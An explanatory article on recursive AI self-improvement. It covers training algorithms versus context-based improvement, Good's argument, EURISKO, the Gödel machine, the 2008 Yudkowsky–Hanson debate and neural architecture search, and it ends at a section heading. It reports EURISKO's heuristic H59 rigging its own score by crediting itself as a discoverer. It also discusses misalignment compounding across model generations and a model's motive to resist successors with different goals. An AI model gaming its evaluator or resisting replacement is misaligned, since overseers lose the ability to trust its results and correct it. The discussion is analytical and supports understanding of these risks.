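# AI self-improvement through better training algorithms: how it works, why it has become harder, and how it compares with improvement through context

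## What it means for an AI to improve its own training

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system to increase its own capabilities or those of its successor. In the oldest version, a program finds a better way to learn, which makes it better at finding further improvements. A cheaper version, which has spread with language models, leaves the learned part of the system unchanged and improves the instructions, notes and tools around it. The two versions differ greatly in cost and speed because of how language models are made.

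### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. They start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Training is the process of setting the weights, which then store all the model's information about subjects such as French grammar and the Python programming language.

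Developers make several choices before training starts. The *architecture* is the layout of the calculation. Most leading models use the transformer, in which an "attention" step gives more influence to the parts of the text that matter most for the token at hand. The *objective* is the quantity that training pushes down. In the first stage this is prediction error: if the model gave the token that really came next a probability of p, the error is −log p, which is zero for a confident correct guess and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns errors into new weights. In its simplest form, for each weight w,

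w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the average error on a batch of text, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error rises as w rises, and η is the step size. Every weight moves a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and then the next batch comes in. Optimizers in real use keep this skeleton and add to it. AdamW, for years the usual choice, keeps running averages of past slopes, so that each weight gets a step size of its own. A *schedule* sets how the steps shrink over the run, and a *data recipe* sets which texts go in, in what proportions and order. Together these choices make up the *training algorithm*: everything that turns data and compute (the calculations that chips perform) into weights.

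The first stage, pretraining, trains the model on an immense body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not yet do as users ask, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use the same method on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. For coding tasks, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests. These later stages used to need little compute compared with pretraining, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,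 Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, reports that they have begun to match and even exceed pretraining's compute.

After that, developers usually freeze the weights, so using the model doesn't change them. Anything the model picks up during a conversation is held only in its *context*, the text it is working from, and is lost when that text is gone. To do more than answer questions, the model also needs a *harness* (or "scaffold"), the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control flow. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) represents such a system as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. This notation is useful because any lasting change to a working system has to be a change to one or the other.

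### Five places to make a change

Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 coding tasks, or 60%, and its developers want a higher score. For now, it doesn't matter whether the ideas for raising it come from the developers or from the model.

| Place of the change | Example | What has to run again | Rough wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | A new optimizer that reaches the same prediction error with less compute | Pretraining and every later stage | Weeks to months |
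| Training data | A fresh batch of programs with working tests, chosen by the old rules | The stage where the data enters, and every later one | Days to months |
| Code that runs on the chips | A faster routine for multiplying tables of numbers | A check of speed and correctness | Minutes to hours |
| Weights | More reinforcement learning on tasks like the 200 failures | One late stage of training | Hours to weeks |
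| Context and harness | An instruction to write and run a test before handing in an answer | The 500 tasks | Minutes to hours |

These waits are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend on the size of the model and the number of chips available. In practice, researchers don't do a full pretraining run to test every idea about optimizers. They first do a *proxy run*, in which they train one small model with the old optimizer and another with the new one, and compare the results. This shortens the wait to hours or days, but it leaves researchers unsure how much the new optimizer would help in a full run, since some gains change in size as training compute grows.

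Faster chip code is an unusual entry in the table because it leaves the score at 60%. It performs the same calculation and produces the same weights, but training finishes sooner. Developers save time and money, which they can spend on a longer run or more experiments. Real speed-ups often combine this kind of gain with a better training algorithm. In *ZGCM-1*, Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.39 billion weights and reached a given prediction error about 4.2 times faster than with a standard setup. They replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, which changes how the weights move at each step. They also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which mostly lets the chips finish each step sooner.

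The difference between changing the weights and changing the training algorithm is easier to miss. More reinforcement learning on the tasks a model failed updates only that model's weights, using an existing method. A better optimizer changes the method itself, which benefits every model later trained with it. Much of the literature on "self-improving" models is about changing the weights. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, for instance, improving the model means updating its weights from its own experience, usually with a known learning method.

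The two routes that matter most here are named after two of the five places. On the *algorithmic route*, an AI system finds a better training algorithm, and developers (or the system itself) use it to train a successor. On the *context-based route*, the weights stay fixed and the system improves its prompts, memory, stored skills or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* notes that context-based changes are typically faster and easier to undo; deleting a bad instruction, for example, takes only a moment. They also tend to depend more on the setting that produced them. An instruction to test before submitting may raise the coding score to 64% without improving the model's performance in chemistry.

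Genewein and colleagues compare improvement through training and improvement through context to biological and cultural evolution. Changes to code and design are "genetic" because they determine what a system could become with ideal data and compute. Papers, tools, notes and worked solutions are "memetic" because later readers can use them without repeating the thinking behind them. The two routes overlap when notes that help one model are used to train its successor, since this can turn an improvement in context into an improvement in the weights.

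### The loop, and what makes it recursive

Improvement at any of these places follows the same four steps. Someone or something *proposes* a change, *tests* it, *keeps or discards* it based on the result, and *reuses* what survives as the starting point for the next proposal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a small example. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speed-ups, since they depend heavily on how slow the starting code was.

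The second step matters most. The *evaluator* is whatever decides that a change is good enough to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes an evaluator in its definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning without one. Even an unbiased evaluator is noisy. A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500), so a rise to 62% is weak evidence of improvement by itself. A loop that keeps every apparent gain will accumulate changes that do nothing.

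A worse problem comes from optimizing against a test for a long time. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training stages of a model with 30 billion weights without human intervention, through four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to data and recipe, launched the runs, read the results and chose what to keep. Partway through, candidates were setting records on its internal test while their scores on the outside target did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a record on the internal test as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. This is encouraging evidence that such loops can catch the problem, but the system could do so only because it had an outside score for comparison.

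None of this is recursive yet. When Claude runs a loop that makes a small model train 52 times faster, the loop improves the small model's training code but doesn't make Claude any better at the job. Whether a loop is recursive depends on where the gain goes in the fourth step. In most AI-aided research, the products get better while the efficiency of the research process stays the same, as *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes at the outset. Recursion means applying the process to itself. Suppose the model that scored 60% devises a better optimizer, its developers use it to train a successor that scores 66%, and the successor then looks for the next optimizer. The loop is recursive if the successor is better at that search than its predecessor was. The higher coding score doesn't establish this, because a model may get better at writing programs without getting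 better at guessing which optimizers are worth trying.

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement by an AI system that also makes it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose scheme *ReSI* (2026) adopts, distinguishes it from improvement within a fixed algorithm, such as a model repeatedly training on its own best answers by the same method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres can be recursive as a whole if the gains from each cycle add to its capacity for the next. The definition does not require a single program that edits its own code.

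### Assistance, leadership and acceleration

Companies use the term more loosely. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others mean only a fully autonomous process, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026). Anthropic uses a strict definition, under which a system must be able to design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. The company says it does not have such a system. Claims about "self-improving AI" therefore need to be sorted first by how much of the work the AI does, and then by whether the improvement is speeding up by itself.

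At its most modest, AI self-improvement means that AI assists engineers. For example, an engineer has an idea for an optimizer and a model writes the code. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that this has gone on for years. Models now write much of the code, and Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude.

Further along, AI leads the work. People set a goal, such as a coding score of 70% on the same compute budget, and the system designs the experiments, runs them and reads the results. According to the Los Angeles Times story, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in roughly this sense, meaning that Claude could finish most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Such averages hide differences between kinds of work. Nine core members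 of the ZGCM-1 team rated AI autonomy in eleven kinds of work from 1 (basic assistance) to 5 (full autonomy). The team settled on level 4 for running and monitoring experiments but only level 2 for designing architectures and learning algorithms, and no one rated either design task above 3. These ratings are one team's impressions of its own tools, but they suggest that the work the algorithmic route depends on most is among the work AI leads least. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2026), finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

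*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that capability grows faster and faster even though outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay the same. It concerns the rate of progress, not who does the work, so a fully autonomous loop could fail to accelerate. If the first cycle makes the system 10% better at research, the next 5% and the one after that 2.5%, each cycle builds on the last, but progress slows towards zero. Gains amplify only above a certain threshold, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tries to define. Rapid progress at a company that is also hiring researchers and buying chips does not show self-sustaining acceleration, because the extra people and chips might account for all of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies do not systematically report figures that would help to distinguish the two, such as how much of a model's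 improvement comes from ideas generated by AI.

### Why a fast loop is dangerous

The case for treating AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk rests mainly on speed. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Safety tests, outside audits and legislation take anywhere from days to years, and most of them do not speed up when AI research does. If successors arrive faster than anyone can examine them, flaws can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic raises the possibility that the occasional misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A company's research agents also have an insider's access to its code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who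 compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Improvement through training algorithms is harder to check than improvement through context, because a person can read a new prompt, whereas a new algorithm produces billions of new weights whose behaviour testers have to probe from scratch. OpenAI, which is working towards an automated AI researcher, acknowledged in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

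Genewein and colleagues allow that such a loop might lead to explosive progress, but they note that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. A new training algorithm ultimately has to be tested in a training run.

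## Programs meant to rewrite themselves, 1965–2008

The idea of an intelligence explosion is decades older than large training runs. From the 1960s to the 2000s, most people who took it seriously pictured an AI as a hand-written program that would improve itself by editing its own text. Editing text is quick, so if they were right, a self-improving system would not have to wait weeks for each result.

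### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

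The early steps of the argument are hard to dispute if one accepts the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. People would design the first such machine, and it would be better than people at design, so it should be able to improve on their design. The definition is strict, though. A machine that outperformed every doctor and lawyer but only matched engineers at designing machines would not qualify, so the argument would not apply to it.

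The last step, from better machines to an explosion, needs a premise that the definition does not supply: each gain in design ability must buy a further gain at least as large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of design ability, and each later gain is r times the one before. The total gain is then

10 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

If r is 0.8, the total gain never passes 50 points. If r is exactly 1, ability rises by 10 points every generation. If r is 1.2, the tenth gain is about 52 points and the gains keep growing. An explosion in calendar time also requires that the generations don't take longer and longer to build.

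The definition does not fix the value of r. Much of Good's paper presents a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memories, because he thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. He opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

### EURISKO

A working program can provide some evidence about whether gains shrink or grow. The best-known early attempt at a program that rewrites itself came from Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, after the failure of his earlier program, AM (for "Automated Mathematician"). AM started with 115 concepts in set theory and a large stock of *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme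 cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM found little more of value. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), a journalist's account based on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of worthwhile new concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%. AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which gave poor guidance once the program had moved on to arithmetic.

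To fix this, he let the program work on its heuristics too. In EURISKO, which he started in 1976, every concept is a *unit*, a record with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game has slots for what kind of thing it is, who or what created it, and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for its conditions and actions. A rule such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it" can therefore act on multiplication or on another heuristic. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules (*EURISKO*, 1983).

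In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so a rule in EURISKO proposed generalising it. EURISKO considered H12 only when several conditions all held. It made a copy that needed just one of them, by replacing an AND with an OR. EURISKO considered the copy much more often than H12, but the copy was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the system permanently. This was a small example of recursive self-improvement, because the program had changed how it would change itself in future.

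EURISKO's greatest success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than 100 pages. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could hold up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and wrote candidate design rules, which guided the next round of variations. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. After about 10,000 battles, EURISKO had produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of a few huge ones. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981.

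The organisers then changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet. This win is better evidence of recursion than the first, because what EURISKO had gained from the first search made the second one faster. Many of its old design rules were now useless, but the general ones still held, especially one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. According to Johnson, the organisers published the final game rules only about a week before the tournament, which Lenat said would have been too little time in the first year.

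Lenat played a large part in both wins. Every morning he read through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to EURISKO. He also acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes. Under the game's rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

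The same kind of search found loopholes in EURISKO itself. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and could not at first see what it did. It turned out that whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 had not become good at passing a test. It had altered the records from which EURISKO worked out the score. Since heuristics could reach all of EURISKO's code, they could also reach any safeguard that Lenat added, and he ended up placing a small layer of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. From then on EURISKO could rewrite almost everything except part of its own evaluator. (Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. It was machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first.)

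EURISKO achieved less outside the war game. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report some novel designs and design rules for three-dimensional circuits in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. In elementary mathematics, EURISKO found 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did worst at improving its own program. It made a few useful changes, such as using a faster equality test, but most of its changes were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat had stored the program's control code as units so that EURISKO could modify it, but says that the attempts "always resulted in bugs".

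Lenat's explanation begins with representation. AM made small edits to short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language so close to mathematics that an edited definition usually defined another sensible concept. The conditions and actions of heuristics could each run to more than a page of code, and an edit to code that long nearly always broke it. Over six years, Lenat split the heuristics into dozens of narrow slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and edits then began to produce useful heuristics. But a person had redesigned the heuristics so that the program could improve them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concede that discovering new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had first thought.

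Testing also slowed progress. Lenat estimated that checking a new heuristic took about ten times the effort of checking an ordinary concept, because it might require using the heuristic to make and test a dozen concepts. Recursive loops face this difficulty in general, because a better way of finding products has to produce several before anyone can judge it.

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, offers a different explanation, that learning happens at the edge of what a learner already knows, so a program that knows little learns slowly. EURISKO knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. By then he had spent five years on CYC, a project to enter millions of facts of common knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He half-jokingly predicted that it would reach this point on September 1, 1994. According to *Lenat's creativity*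 (1993), he had come to regard both AM and EURISKO as ultimately unsuccessful as creative discovery systems. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observes that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

The r in Good's missing premise was below 1 for EURISKO, and Lenat had to keep intervening to sustain its progress. EURISKO was only one program, running on the personal workstations of the early 1980s, so its results don't show what r would be for a far more capable system.

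### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept changes that seemed to work, and it gave H59 very high scores. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 and more fully in 2007, keeps only changes that it can prove are worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system of arithmetic can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one, and runs a *proof searcher* alongside it. It also has a *utility function*, u, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and a list of axioms in formal logic. The axioms state what each instruction of its computer does and how long it takes, how the environment behaves (with probabilities where this is uncertain), when rewards arrive, and what the machine's own program is, including the proof searcher.

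A program can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress of descriptions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) relies on a standard result from the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, to do this. The program has two parts, a working body and a stored description of that body. The body uses the description twice, once as instructions for rebuilding the body and once as data to copy, so the description does not have to include a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-improving program built this way is equivalent, in a precise sense, to a Gödel machine.

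The proof searcher goes through possible proofs systematically. It is looking for a theorem of one particular form, about some specific piece of code that would rewrite the machine:

u(run this rewrite now) > u(leave the program alone and keep searching)

The original program keeps running until the machine finds a proof. The machine then immediately runs the rewrite, which may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

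Suppose the machine has time for 1,000 more games, with an expected reward of 0.5 from each, or 500 in total. A rewrite would raise the reward to 0.6 per game but take as long to install as 100 games. The expected total would then be 900 × 0.6 = 540, so the rewrite is worth installing if no better one is expected. With time for only 500 more games, the rewrite would lower the expected total from 250 to 400 × 0.6 = 240, so the machine should keep its current program. The axioms include running times, so the proof has to take all this into account.

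The right-hand side of the inequality makes the Gödel machine what Schmidhuber calls *globally optimal*. It represents the value of continuing to search, including any better rewrites the search would later find. A proof that a rewrite exceeds this value therefore shows that it is not worth searching further before making the change. A rule that accepted any improvement on the present program might settle for a mediocre change that ruled out an excellent one. The same theorem covers changes to the task program, the searcher, and anything that might improve the searcher, so the machine needs no separate improver for each level.

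The guarantee for a Gödel machine holds only relative to the machine's axioms and covers only rewrites that it can prove worthwhile. The machine may take a long time to find such a proof, or may never find one. If it never does, it keeps running its first program, somewhat slowed by the search.

This is the main reason no useful implementation followed. Proofs are long, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. With ten permissible choices at each of 40 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to consider. The axioms are also a problem, because nobody can write down the behaviour of the internet or a stock market in formal logic the way people can write down the rules of chess. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. A Gödel machine can still run, since it skips any modification it can't prove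 to be an improvement, but it may have to skip nearly all the valuable ones. For example, engineers adopted AdamW, the optimizer described earlier, because it worked well in experiments, without anyone first proving from axioms that it would train a better language model.

Zhang and colleagues point out that later systems with "Gödel" in their names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have dropped the proofs and instead judge changes by tests and statistical estimates. This makes them possible to build, but it also brings back the problem Lenat had with H59.

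### Seed AI and the 2008 debate

In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a *seed AI* that would understand its own source code, including what each part was for. It would use this understanding, rather than editing blindly or waiting for proofs, to rewrite the code to think better while preserving its original goals. Self-improvement would be its main way of becoming more capable. He expected a newly built seed AI to stall almost immediately if left alone, so programmers would have to help it along until its improvements were large enough to set off further ones.

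In two blog posts in December 2008, Yudkowsky argued for his view of what would happen next. "Recursive Self-Improvement" separates the levels at which a mind can get better. A person can solve a problem, learn a fact, or learn a method for finding facts, such as science. All of these depend on the brain's own algorithms, which evolution built and no person has been able to rewrite. If someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, the request looks like any other programming task. But if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one and approach its next task with a better memory, so the mind being redesigned is also the one doing the designing.

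"Hard Takeoff", the next day's post, turns this into a claim about speed. With m as a fixed rate and t as time, Yudkowsky contrasted two equations:

y = m·t  and  dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

A constant process adds the same amount in every period, while a process that feeds its output back into itself adds an amount that depends on how much there is already. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year leaves its owner with $400 after 30 years if the owner keeps the interest as cash, and about $1,745 if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky argued that when an AI has several such feedback loops at once, its improvement should either die out quickly or grow explosively. A gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He discussed EURISKO as a case of improvement dying out, because its self-improvements had not led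 to enough new ones.

Gradual improvement is possible under a wider range of conditions than he suggested. For example, if the rate of improvement rises with the square root of capability, then capability grows with the square of time, so it neither stalls nor explodes. Exponential growth can also be slow. The world economy reinvests its output and has grown by a few per cent a year.

That comparison was close to an objection from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who debated Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Hanson pointed out that feedback loops are common. Better tools have long helped people make better tools, and new ideas have helped them find more ideas. These loops have produced growth across whole economies, because innovations are mostly small, come from many places and spread through trade and copying. He saw no good reason to expect one AI project to go from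 unnoticed to dominant within weeks. He also took Lenat's later work seriously. He thought the lesson of EURISKO was that researchers overrate clever architectures and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Since it takes many people to accumulate knowledge, he thought no single insight would put one project far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that this confused improving the brain with improving what people do with it. Inventing science doesn't change the inventors' brains, and neither does inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors. All of the economic growth in Hanson's record came from roughly the same brain. He suggested chimpanzees as an example of what happens when the brain varies, since their brains are built on a similar plan but they have almost no technology. He compared a database of hand-entered facts without the right algorithms underneath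 to a tape recorder playing back human words. He also doubted that AI projects with different designs could trade their advances as easily as firms trade goods, so he thought a leader might keep its lead.

The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that changes to a mind's basic algorithms can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence of how hard such changes are to find, and evolution took millions of years to find these. Hanson's economic record is also limited, because it contains no case of a mind that redesigns itself. The later history of language models supports Hanson and Lenat on the importance of knowledge. But a general learning algorithm extracted that knowledge from text, without people entering it by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the algorithm has to come first.

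### Whether the picture survives deep learning

EURISKO, the Gödel machine and seed AI all relied on a program compact enough to read and on goals that someone could check from one version to the next. EURISKO and seed AI also needed tests that were practical to run over and over. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, undermines all three conditions, and in the 2020s some of Yudkowsky's readers began to ask whether his kind of recursive self-improvement still made sense.

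Their first doubt is whether a model could interpret its own workings well enough to edit them. A seed AI would read its code, find a clumsy memory routine and replace it. A language model's memory is spread through its weights, and nothing in training required them to form separate modules with one purpose each. Lenat had already seen the problems that arise when a program edits a page of code whose parts it can't interpret, and they are far worse in a trained network. Tools for inspecting networks may eventually make some direct edits practical, but a model's weights are nothing like as readable to it as a program is to a programmer.

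The second part of the sceptics' argument is cost. If a model can't usefully edit its weights, it has to train a successor to get a better mind, and the cost of even small trial models adds up. At $2 million each, 3,000 of them would cost $6 billion, whereas EURISKO ran its 10,000 battles on a few office machines. This kind of loop can still be recursive, but construction, chip supply and budgets limit its speed. The sceptics conclude that people who expected self-rewriting code to produce a takeoff in days or weeks should now think it less likely, and that many have not adjusted their views.

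The best reply to the sceptics is that a network's source code is the code for its training algorithm, not its weights. On this view, the weights are the compiled program, the long string of machine instructions that a computer runs. Software engineers rarely edit those instructions directly. They edit the short, readable source and compile it again. People wrote the training code, it is short enough to read, and a model that programs well can rewrite it.

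The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it in effect describes the algorithmic route. It restores legibility but doesn't reduce the cost, because "compiling" here means training. Sceptics also argue that better source code may not gain very much, because many interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, and mathematicians have proved that for some of them no algorithm can avoid this. These proofs still leave plenty of room for improvement. A training method that is four times faster, like ZGCM-1's, doesn't break any mathematical limit. Nor do the specialised solvers that now handle logic puzzles far beyond any unaided person, though the worst cases remain intractable. How much further training algorithms can improve is a question for experiment.

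Goals are harder to preserve when a system improves itself through training. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite with its existing utility function, and Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to keep its goals through each change. Training doesn't ensure that a successor will be judged by the current model's goals or inherit them. A model that improves the training code can read every line of it and still be unable to predict what its successor will try to do. If the model had goals of its own, it would have a reason to hesitate, because its successor might not share them.

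## Automated search for network designs and learning rules, 2016–2023

From about 2016, researchers at Google and elsewhere began to automate parts of the design of training algorithms. They gave up self-modification, the most ambitious feature of EURISKO and the Gödel machine, and kept the program that ran the search separate from the networks and learning rules it searched for. People chose a *search space*, the set of designs the program could propose, and an evaluator, usually a short training run. The program then tried thousands of designs. Total compute was roughly the number of trials times the compute per trial.

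### Neural architecture search

A neural network can design another by generating a list of choices that specifies its architecture. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small network, the *controller*, to design larger ones for recognising images. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters (small patterns that the network slides across an image), with four options for each, and which earlier layers to connect. Even without counting the possible connections, a 15-layer network had 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs. The researchers fixed almost everything else, including the optimizer.

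Each proposed network trained for 50 passes over 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its accuracy on another 5,000 photographs, cubed, became the reward R. Cubing magnifies differences near the top, so a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% raises R from 0.73 to 0.86. The controller then learned from the result by reinforcement learning:

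θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∂ log P/∂θ

Here θ is the controller's weights, P is the probability it had given to that design, α is a step size and b is a running average of earlier results. If a design beat the average, the controller became more likely to propose it and others like it.

The controller tried 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the search took three to four weeks, which comes to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

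With only filters and connections to choose, the controller found a network with a 5.50% error rate. Letting it also choose how far each filter moves at a time raised the error slightly, to 6.01%, because the space was larger and harder to search. The researchers then allowed two layers that shrink the image, at positions they had picked, and the error fell to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65% with 37.4 million weights. The best hand-designed network of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74%, though another hand-designed network had already reached 3.46% with fewer weights. The search, with a good deal of human help, had therefore roughly matched the best human work.

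Zoph and Le also searched for a better *cell*, the repeated unit of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. They measured the results by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average prediction error. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 60 equally likely words. The best new cell reached 62.4 in a model with 54 million weights, beating the previous record of 66.0. It also slightly improved Google's translation system, and Google added it to TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. But the transformer, which people designed, soon replaced recurrent networks in language modelling, so the cell had little use there.

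### The random-search critique

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search, which picks designs without learning from earlier results, and the controller did better. Many later papers made the same comparison much less carefully. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that two leading papers tested only between one and 24 designs in their random searches.

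They tested it more fairly in two ways. First, they stopped training weak candidates early. Every design trained for one pass over the data, the best quarter trained for four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. On Penn Treebank, this covered more than 300 designs in two GPU-days. Second, they used *weight-sharing*, in which one large network holds weights for every possible design and each candidate uses the ones it needs. This gives each candidate a rough score without training it separately.

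"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compares two versions of random search with ENAS and DARTS. One version stops some candidates early, and the other shares weights among candidates, as ENAS and DARTS do. ENAS trains a controller much as Zoph and Le did, while DARTS represents the choice between operations as adjustable numbers and tunes them by gradient descent.

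| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random-search baseline | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight-sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

DARTS still had a small lead on images. On text, random search with weight-sharing did better, although a second run with different random numbers reached only 56.5, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that clever search added little in these spaces. People had filled them with components that already worked, so a random sample of a few hundred designs was likely to include a good one.

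By 2019, people had tuned an ordinary recurrent network with 24 million weights to a perplexity of 57.3 (lower is better). Zoph and Le's automatically designed cell had reached 62.4 with more than twice as many weights. A hand-designed variant of the ordinary network reached 54.4, better than any of the automatically designed cells in the comparison.

Li and Talwalkar also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the 12 papers on new search methods that had appeared at three major conferences since 2018. All 12 left out the random seeds, and several left out the code. Short trials were misleading too. When Li and Talwalkar retrained the best networks from four runs of DARTS, the one that ranked first after 100 passes over the data ranked last after 600. Any loop that judges ideas by proxy runs like these has this problem, however good the ideas are.

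### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

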